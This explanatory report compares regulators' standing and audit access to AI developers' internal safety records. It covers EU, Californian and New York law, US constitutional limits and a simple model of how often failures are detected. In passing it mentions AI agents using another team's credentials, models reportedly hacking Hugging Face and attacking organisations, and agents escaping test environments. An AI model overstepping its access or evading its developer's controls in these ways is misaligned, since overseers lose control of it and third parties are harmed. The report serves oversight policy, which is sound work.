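# Regulator Access to AI Developers' Internal Safety Records: Standing Access and Audit Access Compared

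## What are standing access and audit access, and which records do they open?

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) keep extensive records on the safety of their systems, including test results, incident tickets, monitoring alerts, transcripts of AI agents' actions, risk assessments, and memos recording why someone approved a release. Most of these records never become public, and some would help thieves or rivals if they did. Two broad arrangements determine when and on what terms a regulator, meaning a public body with legal power over the developer, may read them. Standing access lets the regulator read the records at any time, while audit access lets it read them only when an audit, an inspection or a specific request is open.

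Access matters because developers know far more about their systems than governments do. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose "foundation" models. They attribute surprises like this to a lack of information about what developers are building.

### One alert under each arrangement

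An invented example shows the difference. At 2 a.m. on 3 March, a developer's monitoring software flags an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools. While fixing a bug in the company's own code, the agent tried a password that belonged to another team. The alert contains the time, the agent's identifier, a severity score, the command the agent ran and a passage of its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts). An engineer opens the alert at 9 a.m., decides that the agent made a harmless mistake, and closes it.

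A regulator with standing access to monitoring alerts can read this one at 2:01, at 9, or the following week, without asking anyone. Its staff can see that the engineer closed the alert, disagree, and call the company while the agent is still running. They can do this only if someone is reading the alerts, and access doesn't guarantee that, because a large developer may generate thousands.

Now suppose the regulator has audit access, and an audit of alert handling opens in September, six months after the agent finished its task. The auditors ask for a sample of 200 alerts from the first half of the year. They will read this alert if it is in the sample, if the developer still has it, and if the audit covers agents used inside the company as well as the public product. An unannounced inspection or an audit triggered by a serious incident could come sooner, but a closed alert would not trigger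 either.

Finally, the developer may have only a duty to report. The regulator then learns of the alert if the company decides it is reportable. The company might do so, since Kolt and colleagues include "near misses", harms that did not materialise, among the things developers should report. But the engineer has already classed the event as harmless, and any report the regulator receives will be the company's description of what happened.

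### The definitions

**Standing access** is a continuing right and technical ability to read defined records without a new request each time. A regulator needs both, because without a working connection it would still have to request records in writing, and without the right it could lose the connection whenever the developer chose. The access covers only the defined records, so standing access to monitoring alerts need not include legal advice or training data, for example.

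**Audit access** is access granted for a single audit, inspection or request. It covers only the scope of that exercise and ends afterwards. It may be scheduled, unannounced or triggered by an event.

A **reporting duty** requires the developer to send specified information, such as an incident report, by a deadline. The developer selects what to send. This duty is easy to confuse with access because it often leads to access. In the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, the developer first documents and reports safety information under a reporting duty. The government body then decides how to respond. It may consult its own specialists, ask the developer for more information (about design decisions, for example) or request further safety tests. If the follow-up request lets officials read the underlying records, that is audit access.

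The literature uses "audit" more broadly than this report does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit engagement" for time-bound work at one company, but it also describes "continuous audits", in which auditors have ongoing access and check the company throughout development and deployment. In this report's terms, a continuous audit is standing access held by an auditor.

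### Four things that can vary separately

Standing access varies along at least four dimensions, and a regulator could have a lot of access on one and little on another.

Standing access and audit access differ most obviously in how often information flows. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares several schedules for a developer's own internal auditors, who report to its board. These include annual and quarterly reviews, ad hoc reviews that deliver limited assurance in six to eight weeks, and continuous auditing, in which automated checks detect problems in near real time. A regulator could adopt any of these. How often it gets information depends on how it uses its access as well as on its rights, so officials with standing access who log in once a quarter get quarterly information.

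Access also depends on who chooses the records. If the developer picks which alerts go into a regulator's daily feed, the arrangement amounts to a very fast reporting duty rather than access. Private reviews face the same issue. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions, and interviews with staff. METR could request information but had no power to search for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest random sampling of logs as one safeguard against selective disclosure.

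The third is depth, which the March alert also illustrates. The regulator would learn from a summary that the developer logged 4,000 alerts that month and escalated twelve. A document would be the ticket an engineer wrote about one of them. The raw log contains the alert and the agent's full transcript. With access to the live system, officials could search the monitoring dashboard for the same agent's other runs and check what the software failed to flag.

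Gomez and colleagues sort information in a similar way. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, while procedures and system documentation show how it designed its controls. Incident records and interviews show whether people follow those procedures under pressure. Logs, test files and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) give direct evidence of what the systems do. Sensitivity increases in the same order, from modest for the charts to extreme for the weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax as an example of what shallow access can miss. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies on paper while known vulnerabilities went unpatched.

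Depth of access to records is separate from depth of access to the model. Evaluators call their access "black-box" when they can only question a model and read its answers, "white-box" when they can inspect its weights and internal workings, and "gray-box" when it falls in between. Even complete white-box access need not include records such as incident tickets.

The last is whether the reader works on site. This is mostly a practical matter, though it is the most visible feature of some well-known regimes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Brundage and colleagues describe two ways to protect sensitive material. The auditor can work at the company's premises under controlled conditions, or the company can issue a monitored,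 secured device. A regulator could therefore read alerts every day from its own building, while an auditor could spend a week reading raw transcripts in a locked room at the developer and then lose all access.

In practice these features tend to occur together. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks querying one system and reads a limited amount of non-public information about it. The second level takes months and adds samples of logs, records of previous incidents and staff interviews. The third lasts for years and includes continuous access to internal communications about safety. At the fourth, auditors assume that the company may be actively deceiving them. Longer access is also deeper on this scale, which is a sensible design, but deep access can also be temporary.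 In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and one of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI promised them access to its monitoring systems and the behaviours those systems had flagged.

### The records

Developers organise their files differently, and no standard list of records exists. The classes below draw on the inventory of information sources in Brundage and colleagues, regrouped by what a regulator would want to know.

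| Class of record | What it typically contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and transcripts | Test prompts, scoring rules, model outputs | What a model could do under test, and whether the published summary left out bad results |
| Incident tickets | Reports of failures, with times and fixes | How long a problem lasted before staff noticed it, and whether it came back |
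| Monitoring alerts | Automated flags on model or user behaviour | Warning signs, including those that staff dismissed |
| Logs of internal deployment | Actions, permissions and transcripts of AI systems working inside the company | What a model did before the public, or an outside tester, ever met it |
| Risk assessments | Arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough | Which assumptions carry the argument, and where the evidence is thin |
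| Release decisions | Checklists, approval emails, escalation threads, board minutes | Who approved a release, who objected, and whether the company followed its own rules |
| Security findings | Penetration tests, access reviews, reports of intrusions | How easily someone could steal model weights or tamper with training |
| Staff concerns | Internal complaints, whistleblowing reports, interview notes | Pressure on safety teams, and gaps between written policy and daily practice |

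Internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system within the company, needs its own row because outsiders can easily miss it. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the best-behaved system but not a riskier one. The audit's finding would be correct but would still mislead readers about the company.

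The classes are also more useful in combination, because a regulator who reads only one of the three will see little wrong. The March alert on its own shows an agent trying a password. If the incident tickets contain no matching entry, the regulator learns that nobody followed up the alert. If the next risk assessment states that agents have never attempted unauthorised access, the regulator learns of a more serious problem, which is that the assessment contradicts the alert.

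None of this helps where no record exists. Monitoring software raises an alert only above the threshold the developer has set, and people settle some decisions in conversation. This is presumably why the same inventory also includes attendance at meetings and casual conversations with employees, which a right to read files would not provide.

### Regulators, auditors and evaluators

The same access means different things depending on who holds it, and news coverage often doesn't distinguish between the holders. In September 2026, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", neither of which is a regulator.

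A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to demand information or impose consequences. Legislation creates it, and taxes or industry fees usually fund it. The developer does not choose its regulator. How much a regulator can compel depends on the statute, and existing powers vary a good deal. Legal powers are not enough by themselves. Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient of safety information to have secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and authority to respond.

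Being a public body isn't sufficient either. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2024 the two companies signed memorandums of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, access to new models before and after release. The institute tested models by agreement with the companies, so in that role it was an invited evaluator.

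A *third-party auditor* is a private body that checks a developer against a standard, either because the developer hired it or because a law requires the check. The developer normally pays, which gives the auditor an incentive to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment never depend on the result, but they concede that an auditor may still suspect that future work depends on a favourable one. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor usually cannot force a company to open a file, but it can refuse to give a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues say that it should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason.

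One proposal would leave most of the auditing to private firms, with governments setting the rules and supervising the auditors. Its rationale is that few governments can hire and keep enough specialists. Under this system, a regulator might read an auditor's full report but rarely examine the underlying records.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside researcher who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. So far, this access has depended on the developer's consent, and the developer chooses the evaluator. The leading example is METR's access at Anthropic, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes as roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Funding varies. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies supply access and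 computing credits. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator can compel the developer only as far as its contract allows, though it can also complain in public, within limits, or leave.

Embedded evaluators may see far more than any regulator does but have far less power to act on what they see. Evidence about them therefore helps show what continuing access can find, but it is only indirect evidence of what a regulator would achieve with that access.

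### The trade-off

The case for standing access is that someone outside the company may notice a failure while there is still time to stop it, and that the developer can't tidy up or select the records before an audit begins. But it requires permanent access to some of the most sensitive files in the industry and a permanent staff to read them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a private audit of a few weeks to a few months at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous access would cost several million dollars a year. Constant contact may also bring regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees. Audit access exposes less for a shorter time and lets specialists concentrate on one subject, but it depends on someone choosing the right subject and moment, and on the records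 still existing then. Gomez and colleagues describe much the same conflict even for a company's own auditors, because the technical records that support the strongest conclusions also do the most damage if they leak.

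## What can regulators lawfully demand from AI developers today?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York give regulators no standing access in the sense defined above. They mostly require developers to send reports. EU law also provides audit access, under which officials who open an evaluation can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have. But those powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and so far the Commission is known to have used them only to ask written questions.

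| Power or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Type of access |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: incident reports | Enforceable since August 2026 | Reporting duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 91: requests for information | In force | Audit access if officials ask for records; closer to a reporting duty if they ask for answers |
| EU AI Act, Article 92: evaluations | In force | Audit access, mainly to the model |
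| California SB 53: incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | In force | Reporting duty |
| New York RAISE Act: the same, with a register of developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Reporting duty |
| Illinois SB 315: annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 | Audit access for a private auditor |
| Testing agreements with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | Access by consent, mainly to models |
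| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | No right of access for a regulator |

### Requests and evaluations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other firms build into their products. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both groups.

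*Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Commission could therefore obtain the March alert, in which an agent tried another team's password, if it knew enough to ask for it. A request for every alert since January in which an agent used someone else's credentials would probably be specific enough. A request for everything the monitoring software produces from now on would fit badly with the requirement to specify the information and set a deadline.

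Article 92 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers evaluations. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it needs one of two grounds. The first is that the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient to judge compliance. The second is that it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Only the first ground requires an earlier information request, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes evaluations as a stronger power that builds on such requests.

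Article 92 lets the European Commission access a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means". The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. Officials may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it, and every level of access that the developer gives its employees. They may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what they do, presumably because the developer could learn from the logs what the Commission is testing for.

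This access is deeper than anything a regulator has under the American state laws, but it is access to the model, which doesn't contain the company's incident tickets. It is unclear whether "all levels of access granted to employees" covers the dashboards and alert queues that staff read alongside the model. An official who wants those files has a firmer basis in Article 91.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing them, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources the experts share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. It would have to consider Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, for example, but such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. The experts must also maintain security protocols and keep what they see confidential.

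The implementing regulation comes close to standing access in one sentence, which requires the Commission to define the methods and duration when a developer shares information in "real or near real-time". That sentence is in an article about how documents are sent to and from the Commission, so it probably creates no right to a live feed by itself, and the right would have to come from Article 91 or 92. But it shows that the drafters expected live feeds. A six-month feed of monitoring alerts for one investigation would work just like standing access while it lasted, but it would still count as audit access because it would be tied to that investigation and end with it.

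The main limit on such a feed is proportionality, the EU law principle that a public measure must suit its aim and go no further than the aim requires. Article 91 covers only information that is "necessary", and access in an evaluation must be appropriate to its objectives. The Commission could fairly easily defend a narrow feed that follows up a known failure, but an indefinite feed of everything would be hard to defend and would probably need new legislation.

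Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or withholding access to a model. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the case is urgent and there is initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. This matters for live detection because finding a failure while it is still happening helps only if whoever finds it can act on it.

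### Incident reports and the first EU requests

The AI Office depends day to day on what developers send it. The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that a developer can sign to show that it complies with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories, while Meta declined to sign. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights) within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis.

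The March alert fits none of these categories, because the agent did not harm anyone or break into anything. However, signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years, which partly addresses the concern that records will be gone before an auditor asks for them.

According to the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, developers that refuse to sign may face more requests for information and for model access throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. Audit access could then become frequent enough to resemble standing access, though officials would still have to justify each request separately.

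Incident reports can leave regulators without a full picture of what has happened. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that summer that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed these cases with journalists in Lisbon and confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports. But the reports didn't give her officials an overall picture of how many incidents there had been or which had occurred in Europe, and the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said one reason was that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, a problem that no form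 of access to records would solve.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That date, a Saturday, may be when the news came out, because Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn message Virkkunen posted that weekend.

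According to Mondaq, the figure of more than thirty recipients generally given in news coverage refers to a set of requests about copyright and training data. A separate set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received it. Virkkunen later told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies under binding requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

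The requests were binding even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and faces fines only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. Article 91, which governs models, has no such exception for simple requests. The developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 provides for fines if it doesn't.

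As Virkkunen described them, the safety requests asked companies what they had in place and how they used outside experts to test their models, so the answers will be the companies' own accounts. Article 91 would also allow the Commission to request the tickets and logs behind those accounts, and it may yet do so. In the autumn, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents, with the latest known round on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

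The companies may dispute whether the Act covers these events. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers disagree about its reach because the agents escaped from tests. Some lawyers hold that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this reading, the Commission could demand records of a test after such an escape, but it would have had no right to read any warnings before the escape happened.

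### Reporting duties in the American states

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" and face stricter duties. Any covered developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

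The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from loss of control, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. California would therefore probably never receive a report of the March alert.

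A second duty in SB 53 comes closer to internal safety records. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer writes the summary and can set another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The penalty for each breach is at most $1 million, which for the largest companies is much less than 3% of turnover.

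New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. California has no such register. The register doesn't give regulators access to internal records, but it helps them identify which companies they could inspect.

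Under Illinois's SB 315, private auditors would conduct annual independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state authorise private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. These schemes could give someone outside the company access to raw records, which neither SB 53 nor RAISE does, but state officials would mostly see the results of the reviews.

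### Internal deployment and one-time assessments

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how each of these laws treats systems that a developer uses only inside the company. They found three gaps, the first of which concerns scope. SB 53 and RAISE both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The EU Act refers to systems put into service for a developer's "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as covering most internal deployment, though they consider the boundaries untested.

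Their second point bears most directly on the timing of access. Compliance rules usually assume a stable product that is assessed at a fixed time and reviewed occasionally. An internal system has no customers who need it to stay the same, so its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools and split it into variants whenever that is useful. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Engineers fine-tune it daily through February and add tools and workflows. By March it may be able to do things that nobody has assessed, yet the company has no duty to disclose if each change counted as minor under its own criteria. When the state receives the quarterly summary, the system it describes is already changing again.

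The EU's Code of Practice ties reassessment to events, such as a rise in computing power or access to new tools, instead of to fixed intervals. Kwon and Casper call this approach more direct. But the developer still decides whether a change is "material", and many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review.

The same problem affects audits. Even an auditor who reads everything in January learns only about the system as it was in January. Standing access to a log of model changes and new permissions, though not to quarterly summaries, would let a regulator assess the combined effect of changes that the company had judged one at a time.

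The third gap is that regulators have little way of checking what they receive. Neither American statute gives officials a way to compare a summary with the evaluation data behind it. An agency must also know that a system exists before it can ask about it, and an internal system produces no user complaints, press reviews or outside research. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. That requirement is stronger than anything in state law, but the bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the company. A developer could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill without anyone in government noticing, unless an employee spoke up.

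Kwon and Casper analysed legal texts, so their paper can't show how often developers exploit these gaps. They wrote in January 2026, before the Commission had issued its rules on evaluations or could enforce the Act. The third gap is now narrower in Europe because officials who distrust a summary can demand the underlying records, though they still have to suspect something first.

### Federal powers and voluntary agreements

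US federal agencies have some general powers that predate AI. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, the commission can order companies, including AI developers, to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing. The commission, which focuses on consumers and competition, uses this investigative power one order at a time.

Government AI safety bodies rely on developers' consent instead. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by arrangement with their developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also evaluates models by invitation. Neither can fine a developer that declines, and both mostly examine models rather than incident tickets or decision memos.

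The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, in which six companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. It gives no agency a right to read what those auditors or evaluators see.

### How far the US Constitution would allow standing access

If Congress or a state wanted to go further and give a regulator a permanent connection to developers' safety records, the main constitutional obstacle would be the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches. The Supreme Court applies it to business premises and records as well as to homes. The amendment doesn't restrict a private evaluator whom a developer has invited in, which is one reason METR's access to Anthropic needed only a contract. Trade secret claims are a separate legal issue.

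The usual starting point is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal workplace-safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The statute allowed such inspections without a warrant, but the owner refused, and the Supreme Court sided with him. The Court reasoned that, without a warrant, officials in the field had almost complete discretion over whom to inspect and when. However, it made the warrant easy to get. An inspector needs no evidence of a violation and can simply show that the business was selected under a general plan based on neutral criteria. For AI, this means that a statute could not let officials search a developer's offices and servers without a warrant whenever they liked. It could let them obtain warrants under a published plan, such as one inspection a year of every developer above a certain size. Audit access of this kind,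 whether scheduled or unannounced, is fairly safe from legal challenge.

The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, reasoning that their owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law aimed at car theft, and set out three conditions that make such inspections lawful in closely regulated industries. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

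A standing-access statute would look much safer under the exception for closely regulated industries, but it would be difficult to show that the exception covers AI developers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. Frontier AI has little history of regulation, and existing statutes mainly require reports.

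There are two arguments on the other side. First, a legislature could point to evidence that the most capable models, unlike hotels, pose such a risk. Second, in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court rejected the idea that only the age of a regulatory scheme counts. It observed that a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could otherwise never be open to warrantless inspection, however careful the statute. A detailed licensing regime for frontier developers might therefore qualify over time, though a law that added a data connection to today's light rules probably would not.

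Outside the exception, *Patel* requires that a business get a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before it is punished for withholding records. Los Angeles made hotels keep guest registers and show them to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused committed a crime. The Court struck down the duty to show the registers because hoteliers had no such chance to object. An administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's approval, would have been enough if the hotel could ask an administrative judge to quash it before facing a penalty. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep the registers, and the Court left it alone. By analogy, a law that makes developers preserve agent transcripts for some years is easier to defend in court than a law that lets officials read them at will.

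A statute could let a regulator read alerts as they arrive and still provide review before compliance, by holding the review before access begins. The regulator could, for example, issue an annual order naming the classes of record it wanted to see and why. The developer could contest the order before a judge before the connection opened. Any later extension, such as from monitoring alerts to staff messages, would need another order. This process would be slow in its first year and quick afterwards. It might well satisfy *Patel*, though that decision concerned single demands for a paper or electronic register, and the Court did not consider a permanent feed.

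The case closest to standing access is *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019). A city ordinance required home-rental platforms to hand over data every month on all their bookings in the city, including hosts' names and addresses, to help the city find illegal rentals. A federal district judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found that the platforms had a protected interest in their own business records, and that demanding all of them every month, with no suspicion about any particular host, was probably an unreasonable search even if the city would find the data useful.

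A regulator that demanded a developer's complete logs every day, without stating a reason, would risk the same ruling, particularly if the logs contained customers' conversations. A narrower feed of alerts about the behaviour of the company's own agents ought to be easier to defend, because it would reveal much less about private individuals and the regulator would use it to check on the company rather than to catch its customers. The Supreme Court has also accepted some recurring bulk reporting. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions because the rules named a specific kind of transaction that bore on a legitimate government concern.

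The *Airbnb* ruling was a preliminary decision by a single trial judge and does not bind other courts. New York and Airbnb settled in 2020, and the city replaced its monthly demand with a narrower, quarterly one. The settlement shows how far the city had to cut its demand before Airbnb would accept it, but no judge ruled on the narrower version, so it is unclear how much more a court might have allowed.

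## How does the timing of access change which failures are found?

Auditors who visit once a year are unlikely to catch a failure while it is happening if it lasts only a few weeks, but they may find it later if the records survive. A regulator with standing access could catch the same failure while it is happening, but this is unlikely unless its staff read a good share of the records or have software that picks out the right entries. Timing also affects how often failures happen, because companies behave differently when they expect someone to look. Economists have measured this effect in air pollution, workplace safety and banking, but the evidence applies only partly to AI developers.

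### A simple model of detection

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that audits come every T days and that each takes a single day. A failure starts on a random date and lasts d days. If the auditors arrive while it is under way, they recognise it with probability p. The chance of live detection, in time to stop the failure, is then:

p × min(1, d/T)

The fraction d/T is the chance that an audit date falls within the failure, and the "min" caps it at 1 when failures last longer than the gap between audits. For a 60-day failure, an annual audit and p = 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 60/365, or about 13%. The auditors are skilled, and they miss the failure mainly because no audit takes place during those 60 days.

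Now suppose that the regulator has standing access. The failure leaves k relevant entries in the records, such as alerts or lines in a log. Staff examine a share s of all entries, and when they examine a relevant one they recognise it with probability q. Each relevant entry therefore gives the failure away with probability s × q, and the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − sq)^k

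Suppose the 60-day failure leaves 20 relevant entries, staff examine 2% of all entries, and q = 0.5. (q should be lower than p because an auditor can interview people and follow up, while a reader may see one alert with little context.) Each relevant entry then has a 1% chance of revealing the failure. The chance that none of the 20 reveals it is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the chance of detection is 18%.

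Screening software can raise s without extra staff. At a developer with 4,000 alerts a month, reading 2% means reading 80. If a program scans all 4,000 and selects 80 so that each relevant alert has a one-in-five chance of being included, s is effectively 20% and the chance of detection rises to 88%.

| Arrangement | Chance of finding a 60-day failure while it lasts |
|---|---|
| Annual audit | 13% |
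| Quarterly audit | 53% |
| Standing access, 2% of entries examined | 18% |
| Standing access, screening raises this to 20% | 88% |

Standing access therefore adds little if staff can read only a few of the records. In this example, it beats an annual audit by only five percentage points, and it does worse than the annual audit if staff examine less than about 1.4% of entries. Staff would have to examine about 7% to match quarterly audits.

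How quickly staff read also matters. The 88% includes cases in which they spot only the last entry, on the final day. If the entries arrive every three days, the chance that staff have found the failure passes one half at the seventh entry, around day 21. If staff are working through a 30-day backlog, they see only the first ten entries before the failure ends, and the chance of catching it by then falls to 65%.

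Short failures are hard to catch under either arrangement. An annual audit has a 0.7% chance of catching a failure that lasts three days. If the failure leaves a single entry, like the March alert, standing access has a 1% chance of finding it without screening and a 10% chance with screening. But AI agents work fast, and a failure like the attack on Hugging Face can leave many entries in a short time. With 300 relevant entries, even a regulator that examines only 2% of entries would have a 95% chance of catching the failure, provided its staff read those entries the same day.

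### Finding a failure afterwards

Retrospective detection, finding a failure from surviving records after it has ended, depends much more on how long the developer keeps its records than on how often auditors come. Suppose a failure lasts 60 days and the developer deletes the records 90 days after it ends. An annual audit can find the failure, live or afterwards, only if it takes place within those 150 days. If an audit in that period has an 80% chance of finding the failure, the overall chance is 0.8 × 150/365, or about 33%. If the developer keeps its records for at least a year, an annual audit always takes place before they are deleted, and the overall chance is 80%.

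That assumes the auditors look at the right class of record and recognise an old failure as easily as a current one, which is optimistic. Still, a longer retention period more than doubles what an annual audit can find without anyone reading more files between audits, though live detection stays at 13%.

### What the model leaves out

The formula for standing access treats the entries as independent, but a reader who misunderstands one alert will probably misunderstand the next 19 as well. In the extreme case, the reader recognises either every relevant entry or none of them. The chance of finding the failure with screening then drops from 88% to about 49%, because it cannot exceed the 50% chance that the reader recognises such entries at all. Without screening, it only drops from 18% to 17%. A regulator that invests in screening software therefore also needs readers who understand the entries,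 or several readers who make different mistakes.

Both formulas also assume that the records are complete. If the developer's monitoring software catches only five of the 20 events, or staff leave out the other 15, screening has a 41% chance of finding the failure. If the failure leaves no entries, standing access won't find it, and an auditor who can interview engineers has a better chance.

Regulators can end up examining only a tiny share of records. In the United States, state and local agencies measure air quality and send their readings to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which audits the agencies periodically. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), EPA staff chose about 20 data points for detailed review in a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency. The inspector general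 estimated that the agency would have submitted 446,004 data points on fine particles alone over the three years covered, so the auditors examined roughly one in 22,000. If 20 of those data points showed a problem and the auditors recognized any they examined, their chance of finding it under the model would be below 0.1%.

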